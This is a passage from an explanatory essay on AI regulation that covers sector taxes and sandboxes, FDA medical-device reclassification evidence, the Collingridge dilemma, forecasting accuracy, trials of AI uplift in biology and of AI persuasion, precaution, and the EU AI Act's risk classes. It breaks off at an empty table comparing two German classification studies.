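The ideal tax can differ widely between two sectors that differ only in their damage. Suppose sector A has a social damage of 5 and a private damage of 1. It might be social media, since the paper points out that disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for the platforms. Sector B has a social damage of 2 and a private damage of 1.5. It might be a branch of manufacturing in which a faulty system mostly spoils the manufacturer's own goods. The ideal tax is initially 143% of the new technology's output in A, which amounts to a ban, and 18% in B.

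Suppose the regulator must charge both sectors the same tax. At any moment, both firms would gain the same extra output by switching and would pay the same tax. They differ only in the loss they expect to bear themselves, which is smaller for A. Whenever switching is worthwhile for B, it is therefore also worthwhile for A, so A never switches later than B. Raising the tax delays both firms, and varying it from year to year can't make A wait longer than B, because both always face the same rate.

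The best order for society is the opposite. At the slower growth rate, B should switch after about 29 years and A after about 43. A tax low enough to let B switch on time will already have let A switch, at least 14 years too soon. If the tax is high enough to make A wait 43 years, B has to wait as long. When the firms' order is the reverse of the best order for society, the best uniform tax makes every sector wait until the same date, which depends on their average damage. For A and B, that date comes after about 38 years, which is too late for B and too early for A.

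The same reasoning applies to a blanket testing duty if it costs every firm the same. But it does not apply in every case where sectors differ. If A's private damage were 2 instead of 1, A would be the more cautious firm as well as the more dangerous one. A uniform tax could then get both dates right if the regulator raised it after B switched. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this works in general when private damage rises with social damage. Before choosing separate rules, a regulator should therefore find out whether the firms that could do the most harm to others also have the most to lose themselves.

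### Holding back the most harmful sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which usually means permission to test a product within set limits. In their version, sectors whose social damage is below some level may use the technology whenever they like, and the others must wait until a set date. If the cut-off lies between 2 and 5, B is free to switch and A has to wait. The sectors now switch in the right order, but B still switches about five years too early because its firm ignores a quarter of the damage it might do.

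Adding a small uniform tax solves this. The regulator sets the tax to cover the part of the damage that B ignores, which delays B until year 29. The tax is too low to hold A back, but the sandbox already does that. When the ban on A ends after 43 years, A is willing to pay the tax and switches at once. The table gives approximate dates for each policy if no disaster occurs, using the paper's formulas and the slower growth rate.

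| Policy | B switches after | A switches after |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 years | 18 years |
| Best uniform tax | 38 years | 38 years |
| Sandbox that holds back A | 24 years | 43 years |
| Sandbox and uniform tax | 29 years | 43 years |
| Best for society | 29 years | 43 years |

With many sectors, a tax combined with a sandbox would not fit each one perfectly, but Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that it generally does better than either policy alone. The sandbox can change the order in which sectors switch, while the tax delays those that are free to choose. They recommend a mild blanket rule and a temporary, targeted ban on the most harmful uses.

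### What the regulator would have to know

To set the ideal taxes, a regulator has to know each sector's social damage, its private damage and its chance of getting stuck. According to the working paper, this takes "very detailed information about damages". A sandbox requires less information, since the regulator only has to sort sectors into two groups and choose a date. Even that could be difficult in practice, because firms know their own products best and have a strong incentive to describe them as harmless.

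Sorting the sectors wrongly can be worse than having no rule. If the regulator confuses the two, it makes B wait 43 years and lets A switch after 18. A then does as much expected damage as it would without regulation, and B loses 14 years of useful output. A regulator who cannot tell the sectors apart should treat both as having average damage and make them wait 38 years, which is also what the best uniform tax achieves. The case for separate rules therefore depends on how well the regulator can rank the sectors.

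Acemoglu and Lensman reply that it is reasonable to assume some knowledge, and they point to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by intended use. But a legislature can draw up categories without measuring the damage in any of them, so the list is weak evidence that its ranking is right. Acemoglu and Lensman do say that regulators should update such rules as AI improves and as they learn more about the risks.

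### What happened when a regulator relaxed its rules for some products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices by risk since 1976. Devices in Class III, the strictest class, generally need clinical evidence before sale. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer only has to register its facility. In a survey of mostly young firms, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

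The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a less strictly regulated class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to estimate the effects of the stricter rules. He studied 12 device types, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He also studied a larger set, including ventilator tubing, that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. For each type, he compared changes in innovation and market entry after the move with changes over the same period in similar devices that stayed in the same class. Before the moves, these outcomes had followed similar trends in both groups, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused the later differences.

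The table gives his preferred estimates, which use control devices matched on their earlier record. The figures are yearly averages for one type of device.

| | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
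| New devices submitted to the FDA | 1.0 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (marginal) | 0.21 | −0.4 (marginal) |

Moving a device from Class III to Class II more than doubled patenting and quadrupled submissions of new devices. Later patents also received more citations, so firms were not simply filing more trivial ones. The number of firms submitting their first ever device rose by 600%, but the base was so low that this meant roughly two extra firms every five years for each device type. Submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA reviews and by 50% among those with the most. Strict review had evidently kept out newcomers more than established manufacturers.

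The second move, from Class II to Class I, had a smaller and less certain effect on patents but reduced the price of medical procedures that use the devices. Rogers describes the fall as 32%, but his estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 27%. The estimate covers only 15 device types, which a language model matched to procedures. When professional medical coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%. Prices did not clearly change after moves from Class III to Class II, but Rogers could match only three of those device types.

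### Whether patients were safer

The safety results are harder to interpret. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year whichever control group Rogers used, but only one of the three estimates was statistically significant. He concludes that there was no consistent change, though the figures are also compatible with a serious increase in harm. They do not adjust for how many patients used the devices, so total injuries could have risen because more people had one. Rogers could match only three device types to procedures, which was too few to tell whether the devices had become more harmful or more widely used.

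Serious events appeared to fall steeply after devices moved from Class II to Class I. But the estimated drop in hospitalisations, 1.8 a year, is more than ten times the original level of 0.14, so the number of reports cannot have fallen by that much. Reports about the control devices must have risen, while reports about the reclassified devices rose less or not at all.

Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, offered a possible explanation when discussing an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the devices moved to Class I. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* (Fiedler), he warns that because there were so few reports before 1996, similar trends in that period are weak evidence of what would have happened afterwards.

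In later checks, Rogers found that serious events also fell in reports from people other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect in the same way. Product recalls diverged from the controls about seven years after the moves and eventually fell by about half relative to them. These checks make it less likely that the change in reporting explains the whole improvement, although the size of the improvement remains doubtful.

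Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected many makers of Class II devices from injury claims, and they lost this protection when their products moved to Class I. Large firms, which have more assets for a court to seize, then increased their safety work the most. In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I, but most of their makers could already be sued. New firms entered and patenting rose, while safety did not measurably change. If this explanation is right, patients became safer in the 1990s because the threat of damages replaced a weak review, so removing a review without replacing it is unlikely to have the same result.

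The FDA also chose these devices because it thought lighter rules would be enough. For the 1996 moves it used a score based partly on past deaths and injuries, and for the 1998 moves it required that a device have no reported deaths in previous years. Rogers accepts that his estimates apply only to the lower-risk devices within each class. Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III would apply to the devices that stayed in that class, which have very different profiles. He also asks why Class I and Class II devices with similar records were originally in different classes.

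The age of a device seems to matter as well. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II increases serious events as a share of all reports only if the type has been on the market for less than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff is 63 years. These ages are uncertain, since with another measure of safety the pattern was only marginally significant for the first kind of move and not significant for the second. But the general idea is sensible, because regulators and manufacturers need time to discover how a product fails.

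Strict testing can have benefits that injury counts don't measure. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American rules for medical devices and found signs that the stricter American requirements produced valuable information about quality. A hospital that knows which device works can choose it over the alternatives. Rogers did not measure what buyers lose when they have less of this information.

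### The cost of being first

Strict review can be hardest on the first firm to bring a new kind of product to the regulator. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones. She estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to *Study*, a Fierce Biotech news report on the research, smaller private companies accounted for 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of truly new ones.

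Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell substantially once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Part of the delay therefore comes from uncertainty about what the regulator wants, which a government can reduce without lowering its standards. Setting a different rule for each sector requires more guidelines than setting one rule for all, and a firm that arrives before its sector's guidelines are ready will have to wait.

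The leading American AI companies are so close together that a similar delay, an extra seven months in review, could decide a race by erasing the first developer's lead. If later entrants benefit from the first developer's work with the regulator, being first becomes less valuable. This could reduce the temptation to skip precautions, but it could also discourage firms from attempting new kinds of useful products.

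### How far the device evidence applies to AI

Rogers's results support one part of the case for targeted rules. Strict requirements held back a good deal of innovation in devices that the FDA eventually decided did not need them, and a blanket rule for AI could do the same to low-risk products. But the FDA had already sorted the devices in the study, often with decades of evidence, so the study cannot show that a regulator would sort new AI products correctly, or that exempting them from the start would be safe.

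Few AI products could build up a comparable record, because developers replace the software so often, and years on the market under the same name are little evidence that the current version is safe. For the 1998 moves, the FDA also wanted the characteristics that make a device safe to be well understood. Changes to the device had to be easy for users to notice or unlikely to increase the risk, and unlikely to turn it into a new type of device. A spelling checker could pass, since users see its mistakes. A system that reads scans probably could not, because an update might make it miss a particular kind of tumour without the radiologist noticing any change.

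Lawsuits could replace advance review for some AI products, but only if victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay. They therefore suit missed tumours better than withheld job adverts, which the victims may never discover. Rogers suggests making small device manufacturers carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their safety work. The same requirement could help with small AI developers, although no insurer could cover a disaster on the scale Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind.

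The FDA took about ten years to announce the move of daily-wear contact lenses to Class II, largely because the data it needed were in manufacturers' confidential applications. An AI regulator could face the same obstacle if developers submit test results on condition that they be used only to judge their own products. If the law let the regulator use those results to judge the whole category, the regulator could tell sooner which sectors no longer needed strict rules.

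## Predicting which race will end in harm

The FDA could sort medical devices by their injury records, but a regulator of AI races has to decide which ones to regulate while they are still under way. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) link how hard it is to know each race's risk and speed in advance to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980.

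### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge argued that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and that it is hard to control once they are plain. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his claim that early on "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, noted that Collingridge never framed this as a formal argument, and reconstructed it as one. In simplified form, it has three premises:

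1. A technology is either at an early stage or at a late one.
2. At an early stage, nobody knows enough about its harms to decide how to control it.
3. At a late stage, controlling it is costly and slow.

All three premises of this argument have exceptions. Where they hold, a regulator has no right time to act, because acting early means acting without knowing enough and acting late is very expensive.

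People often know some of a new technology's dangers early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, and scientists know what the exhaust does. Similarly, the goal of an AI race can reveal some of its dangers. For example, people can foresee that an autonomous weapon might kill the wrong person without knowing how the weapon will work.

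Harm is harder to predict when it works in a new way. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes AI as a loosely defined technology whose risks depend heavily on how people use it. A regulator can therefore foresee more about a race to build one product than about a race to build a general-purpose model.

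Late control is not always hard either. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as a leading example of his dilemma, comes from a small number of plants run by competent organisations, which could build in several layers of protection. The only large reactor accident in the United States, at Three Mile Island, has a projected death toll of zero. Regulators have also restrained industries long after they became entrenched, although many people died before the controls worked. Estimated deaths from the pollution of American coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

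A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that technologies are harder to change if they need long lead times, large units, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Data centres fit much of this description better than AI models do. He also thought that competition makes a technology harder to redirect, because rivals concentrate on improving it and stop looking for alternatives. So an AI race could make a product hard to control before it exists.

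The remaining premise, that a technology is either early or late, leaves out the time in between. A developer may have a working system and few customers, so a regulator can test the product before much depends on it. In a fast race this period may be short, and its length is hard to forecast. But the regulator can use it without full knowledge, because it only has to judge whether the harm that precautions would prevent is likely to exceed their cost. Experience with similar technologies may be enough for that.

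### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose 100 races are under way, and 10 would end in harm without regulation. An imperfect test correctly identifies 80% of the harmful races and 80% of the harmless ones. It flags 8 of the harmful races and misses 2. It also flags 18 harmless races, so more than two thirds of the 26 flagged races are false alarms.

Let H be the harm from leaving a harmful race unregulated and C the cost of regulating a harmless one. Assume that regulation prevents all the harm and adds no cost in a race that would have ended badly.

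| Policy | Harmful races left alone | Harmless races regulated | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 | 10H |
| Targeted rule, 80% accurate | 2 | 18 | 2H + 18C |
| Targeted rule, 60% accurate | 4 | 36 | 4H + 36C |
| Blanket rule | 0 | 90 | 90C |

With the 80% test, targeting beats no rule when

2H + 18C < 10H, which means H > 2.25C.

A blanket rule beats targeting when

90C < 2H + 18C, which means H > 36C.

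If regulating a harmless race costs $10 million, targeting is the best policy when a harmful race would cause between $22.5 million and $360 million in damage. The test is useful over this wide range even though most of its alarms are false.

A test that is right only 60% of the time is much less useful, because targeting is then best only when H is between 6C and 13.5C ($60 million to $135 million in the example). If the harm is smaller than that, even the flagged races are not worth regulating. If it is larger, the other races are not safe enough to exempt. As the regulator's predictions become less accurate, this range narrows, leaving mainly a choice between regulating every race and regulating none.

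The result also depends on how well regulation works. If regulation prevented only half of the harm, each limit would double, so the 80% test would favour targeting between 4.5C and 72C. The calculation also treats all harmful races as equally bad. If one of the ten would do far more damage than the rest, catching that race should matter more to the regulator than the test's overall accuracy.

### How well experts have predicted AI's abilities

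A real regulator would not know how accurate its test was until some of the races had ended. Forecasting studies give a rough idea of the accuracy to expect, although they mostly score predictions about AI's capabilities rather than the harm it causes.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

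| What AI achieved | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes are not independent, because the same improvement in language models affected all of them. A regulator also could not correct for the error by expecting every technology to advance faster than experts predict, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

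The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Questions about slow-changing quantities favored the formula, but a regulator most needs warning of a break in the trend.

Knowledge of the field may improve forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress in both years, while machine-learning researchers did better in the second year. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, were among the best calibrated.

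A more recent surprise came in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), set up a monthly survey of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 of them answered, the median expert saw a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. About 14 months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

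An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone does not discredit the panel. Some members had also given low estimates because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But experts have been changing their minds about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months panellists had raised their estimates of the chance that AI will become one of history's most important technologies.

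AI systems may soon make better forecasts than any panel. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. But a regulator needs to compare what would happen with a rule and without one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind in tests about a year earlier. Specialists think the systems have improved since then but still trail the best humans on these questions.

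### Feared harms and later trials

Predicting harm means predicting both what an AI can do and whether people can use that ability to do damage. Many experts have feared that language models would help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this fear in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters.

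Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group, which had no AI, would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

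The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices on these tasks, but it doesn't rule out such a benefit from later models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and users are learning to get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Experiments support some fears about AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and several AI models. In one, champion debaters researched the issues and then argued for policies in text chats, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by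 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effect of talking to AI on people's opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to long text conversations, which strangers online may not do. The experiments show that AI can be very persuasive, but not that it has swung an election.

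This finding carries over to later models better than the biology result does. A more capable model should be able to persuade at least as well under the same conditions, unless its developer prevents it. Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation also supports this, because AI seemed to win by fitting more factual claims into each conversation, and it lost its advantage over debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. However, an experiment with today's models cannot show how much more persuasive future ones will be, or how the public will adapt to them.

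In these studies, forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. One trial does not establish a pattern, but it shows that a regulator cannot simply raise its estimate of harm whenever AI turns out more capable than expected. The persuasion experiments raise another difficulty, because the skill that raised money for a children's charity could also help a fraudster.

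### Why blocked benefits leave less evidence

The benefits of AI are no easier to predict. In LEAP's 2025 survey of experts, a quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. The median forecast was 25% for experts and 45% for superforecasters. LEAP attributes some of the disagreement to different views about clinical trials, drug approval and how quickly companies adopt new methods. Regulators who use a forecast of a new drug's benefits therefore need to account for their own rules, which partly determine those benefits.

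Before an innovation is regulated, its likely benefits often get more attention than its likely harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and enjoyed by identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. Developers therefore have good reason to advertise what their products could do.

A product that a rule stops from being built has no users whose health or income researchers can measure. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites one of the few attempts to measure the lost benefits indirectly. Galasso and Luo found that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability. The fall suggests that companies abandoned some research, but researchers cannot tell from it how many of the missing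 implants would have worked or how many patients they would have helped.

Regulation also makes it harder to check the regulator's predictions. In the screening example, people would eventually see the damage from the 2 harmful races that the test missed. But all 26 regulated races would have ended without harm, so nobody could easily tell the 8 disasters that the rule prevented from the 18 false alarms. A regulator judged by its visible failures would be tempted to flag more races, even if it was already flagging too many.

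Successful precautions can be just as hard to recognise. After the reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011, the authorities evacuated nearby communities. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the disruption killed about 50 ill and elderly people, while projected deaths from radiation round to zero. The evacuation is one reason the public received so little radiation, though these figures alone make it look like a mistake.

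### The dispute over precaution

Some lawyers argue that when prediction is this difficult, a regulator should act without waiting for better evidence. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm if delay could make the harm irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this is a general principle of international law, and that it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

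The argument is strongest for harms that would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. In the screening example, a regulator can accept 2 missed races if society recovers and learns from them. If either could cause extinction, H would be so large that a blanket rule would be better than almost any imperfect test. But the possibility of disaster alone doesn't justify regulation, because people can imagine nearly any powerful technology leading to catastrophe. The regulator still needs some estimate of probability to choose between races.

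Whether irreversible harm justifies waiting also depends on how people discover the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans compares this with a model in which people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of doing damage of 4 in each, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Gans's model then leads to different policies in three situations:

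- If society can abandon the technology after discovering harm, it should adopt it fully at once. This remains true until the chance of harm reaches about 39%, because early use shows whether to continue. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, and 39% follows from the condition in its proof.)
- If society cannot reduce its use later and learns only from use, it should begin at about 69% of full scale.
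- If it cannot reduce its use later but laboratory tests have more than a 37% chance of revealing the harm, it should wait for the tests.

Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution in this model, but it justifies a complete delay only if the delay teaches society enough.

Delaying a system can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator considers holding it back for a year of tests that would reveal any hidden defect. If there is a 1% chance of a defect that would kill 50,000 people, the tests would save 500 lives on average, but the delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths. If the chance is 5%, the tests would save 2,500 lives on average, and the delay would be worthwhile. But if hospitals would notice the defect and withdraw the system after 5,000 deaths, the tests would save only 250 lives on average, even at a 5% risk.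 Those deaths would still be irreversible, but there would be fewer of them, so the case for releasing the system immediately would be stronger.

When delay leads to lost income rather than lost lives, a government can sometimes later compensate those who lose out. This weakens the objection to delay but does not make it negligible. A lost year of growth can matter a great deal to people who would have spent the money on food or medicine, and governments often fail to compensate them.

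A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, which would kill eight billion people, amounts to eight million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A year's delay that removed this risk would be worth the lives lost by holding back thousands of diagnostic systems. But it is very hard to know whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurately people answered short-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were, so a regulator cannot settle the number by asking the forecasters with the best short-term records. The value of a delay also depends on whether researchers can use the extra year to make the technology safer, because otherwise the delay only postpones the risk.

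## Regulating by application

Regulating by application means placing strict duties on uses of AI like hiring and surgery and few or none on games, whatever technique the product contains. The same pattern-recognition technique can choose moves in a video game, rank job applicants or guide a surgeon. A mistake spoils the game, but it can deny an applicant a job or kill a patient. Regulators may know where a finished product could hurt people even if they cannot predict how the race to develop it will end.

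Legislators can often foresee such harms from a product's purpose alone. Employers, for example, were rejecting applicants unfairly long before they had hiring software. A rule for hiring tools also discourages carelessness in the race to build them, because a careless developer cannot sell its product. But the regulator has to assign each product to a use, which is difficult when a product has many.

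### The 2020 White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out an early version of this approach. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed strict duties for applications that met two conditions. The sector had to be one where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use had to be risky too. A hospital's appointment system would normally fail the second condition, because a flaw in it would not be serious enough to justify new legislation. The Commission suggested judging the risk of a use by its effects on people, such as whether it could injure them or change their legal rights.

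This test would miss dangerous uses in unlisted sectors, so the Commission added exceptions. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would count as high-risk in every sector.

The Commission acknowledged that it could not foresee every harm. Some harms arise from patterns in large datasets that a system's developers could not have anticipated at the design stage. Software updates and continued learning can also create risks that were absent when the product went on sale. The Commission therefore wanted to review the list of sectors periodically and perhaps to reassess systems that keep learning.

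The Commission also wanted to reduce legal uncertainty, which can leave authorities unsure whether they may intervene. In its brief on the proposal, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank cep approved of sparing low-risk uses but objected that "high-risk" was too imprecise to give firms legal certainty, because the Commission had not made clear when a risk is "significant".

### The AI Act's classes of use

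The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, replaced the two-part test with lists of uses and products. It has four broad classes.

| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful subliminal manipulation | No sale or use |
| High-risk | Tools for recruitment or credit scoring, many medical devices | Risk management, suitable training data, records, human oversight, accuracy |
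| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content |
| Low-risk | Music recommendations, most video games | Almost none |

The Act treats the marketing, medical and military races differently. Most advertising tools face few duties, but those that place targeted job adverts are high-risk because the Act counts this as recruitment. A system that reads scans for signs of cancer is usually high-risk as a medical device. The Act does not cover weapons because it exempts systems with an exclusively military purpose. National security is the responsibility of the member states, so this exemption does not mean legislators thought the risk was low.

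One of the Act's duties comes close to a blanket rule. It originally required every organisation that develops AI or uses it professionally to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this to a duty to support staff in learning about it, partly because of the burden on smaller firms.

### Entering and leaving the high-risk class

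The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes by which the EU AI Act can class an AI system as high-risk. The first covers products already subject to EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product. The second covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and parts of education and policing.

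A developer cannot avoid the product route by describing its system as a convenience. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. AI that only chooses when to heat the house is not a safety component, because a fault would leave the owner with a cold room or a larger bill.

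For listed uses, classification depends mainly on the developer's intended purpose, which the European Commission would infer from the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If the terms of service forbid using the system for hiring decisions but the sales brochure shows a recruiter using it to rank applicants, the system is still high-risk.

A developer can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk. To qualify for this exemption, the system must do at least one of the following:

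- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other systems, the developer first judges whether the system is high-risk. It must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on request, but it does not need their permission.

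Small differences in a product can determine whether it counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss chatbots that help an official decide who receives public healthcare benefits. A chatbot that gives legal answers about the applicant's case is high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports. This exemption is safe only if the official does the review. If the summary omits a diagnosis and a busy official never opens the full report, the AI has influenced the decision.

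The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. It can add a use that falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the existing entries. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a change and can extend that period by another three. Adding a new area requires new legislation.

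Banning a use also takes legislation, which can be slow. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images spread widely before the EU added a specific ban to the AI Act in July 2026. The ban covers systems built to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack adequate safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The second part applies whatever the system's intended purpose, because the maker of a general image generator could truthfully say it never intended this use.

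### What applies in December 2026

Developers do not have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems yet. The European Union postponed them by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
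| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The legislators said they delayed the rules because neither the technical standards that would show developers how to comply nor the national authorities that would supervise them were ready on time. Other laws continue to apply in the meantime, including those on discrimination, data protection and medical devices.

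Under the amendments, machinery will follow its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Smaller firms may submit simpler technical documents. For other regulated products, the Commission must identify AI Act duties that it can limit because existing product law gives at least as much protection.

A product that goes on sale before the high-risk duties begin can escape them for as long as its design does not change significantly. This covers later copies of the same model as well as those already sold. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that has never met the requirements. (Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

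This exception gives developers a new reason to hurry, because a tool finished in November 2027 would escape duties that a rival's tool finished a month later would face. It could also discourage them from making major safety improvements later, since a significant redesign would end the exemption. However, firms that must redesign their products often to stay competitive will not benefit for long.

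### Sorting real systems into the classes

Two German studies tried to estimate how many products these duties would affect. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified more than 100 systems for use in companies, based on drafts of the law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, completed shortly before the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, classified 628 German AI start-ups. The table includes the unclear cases in both totals.

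| | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
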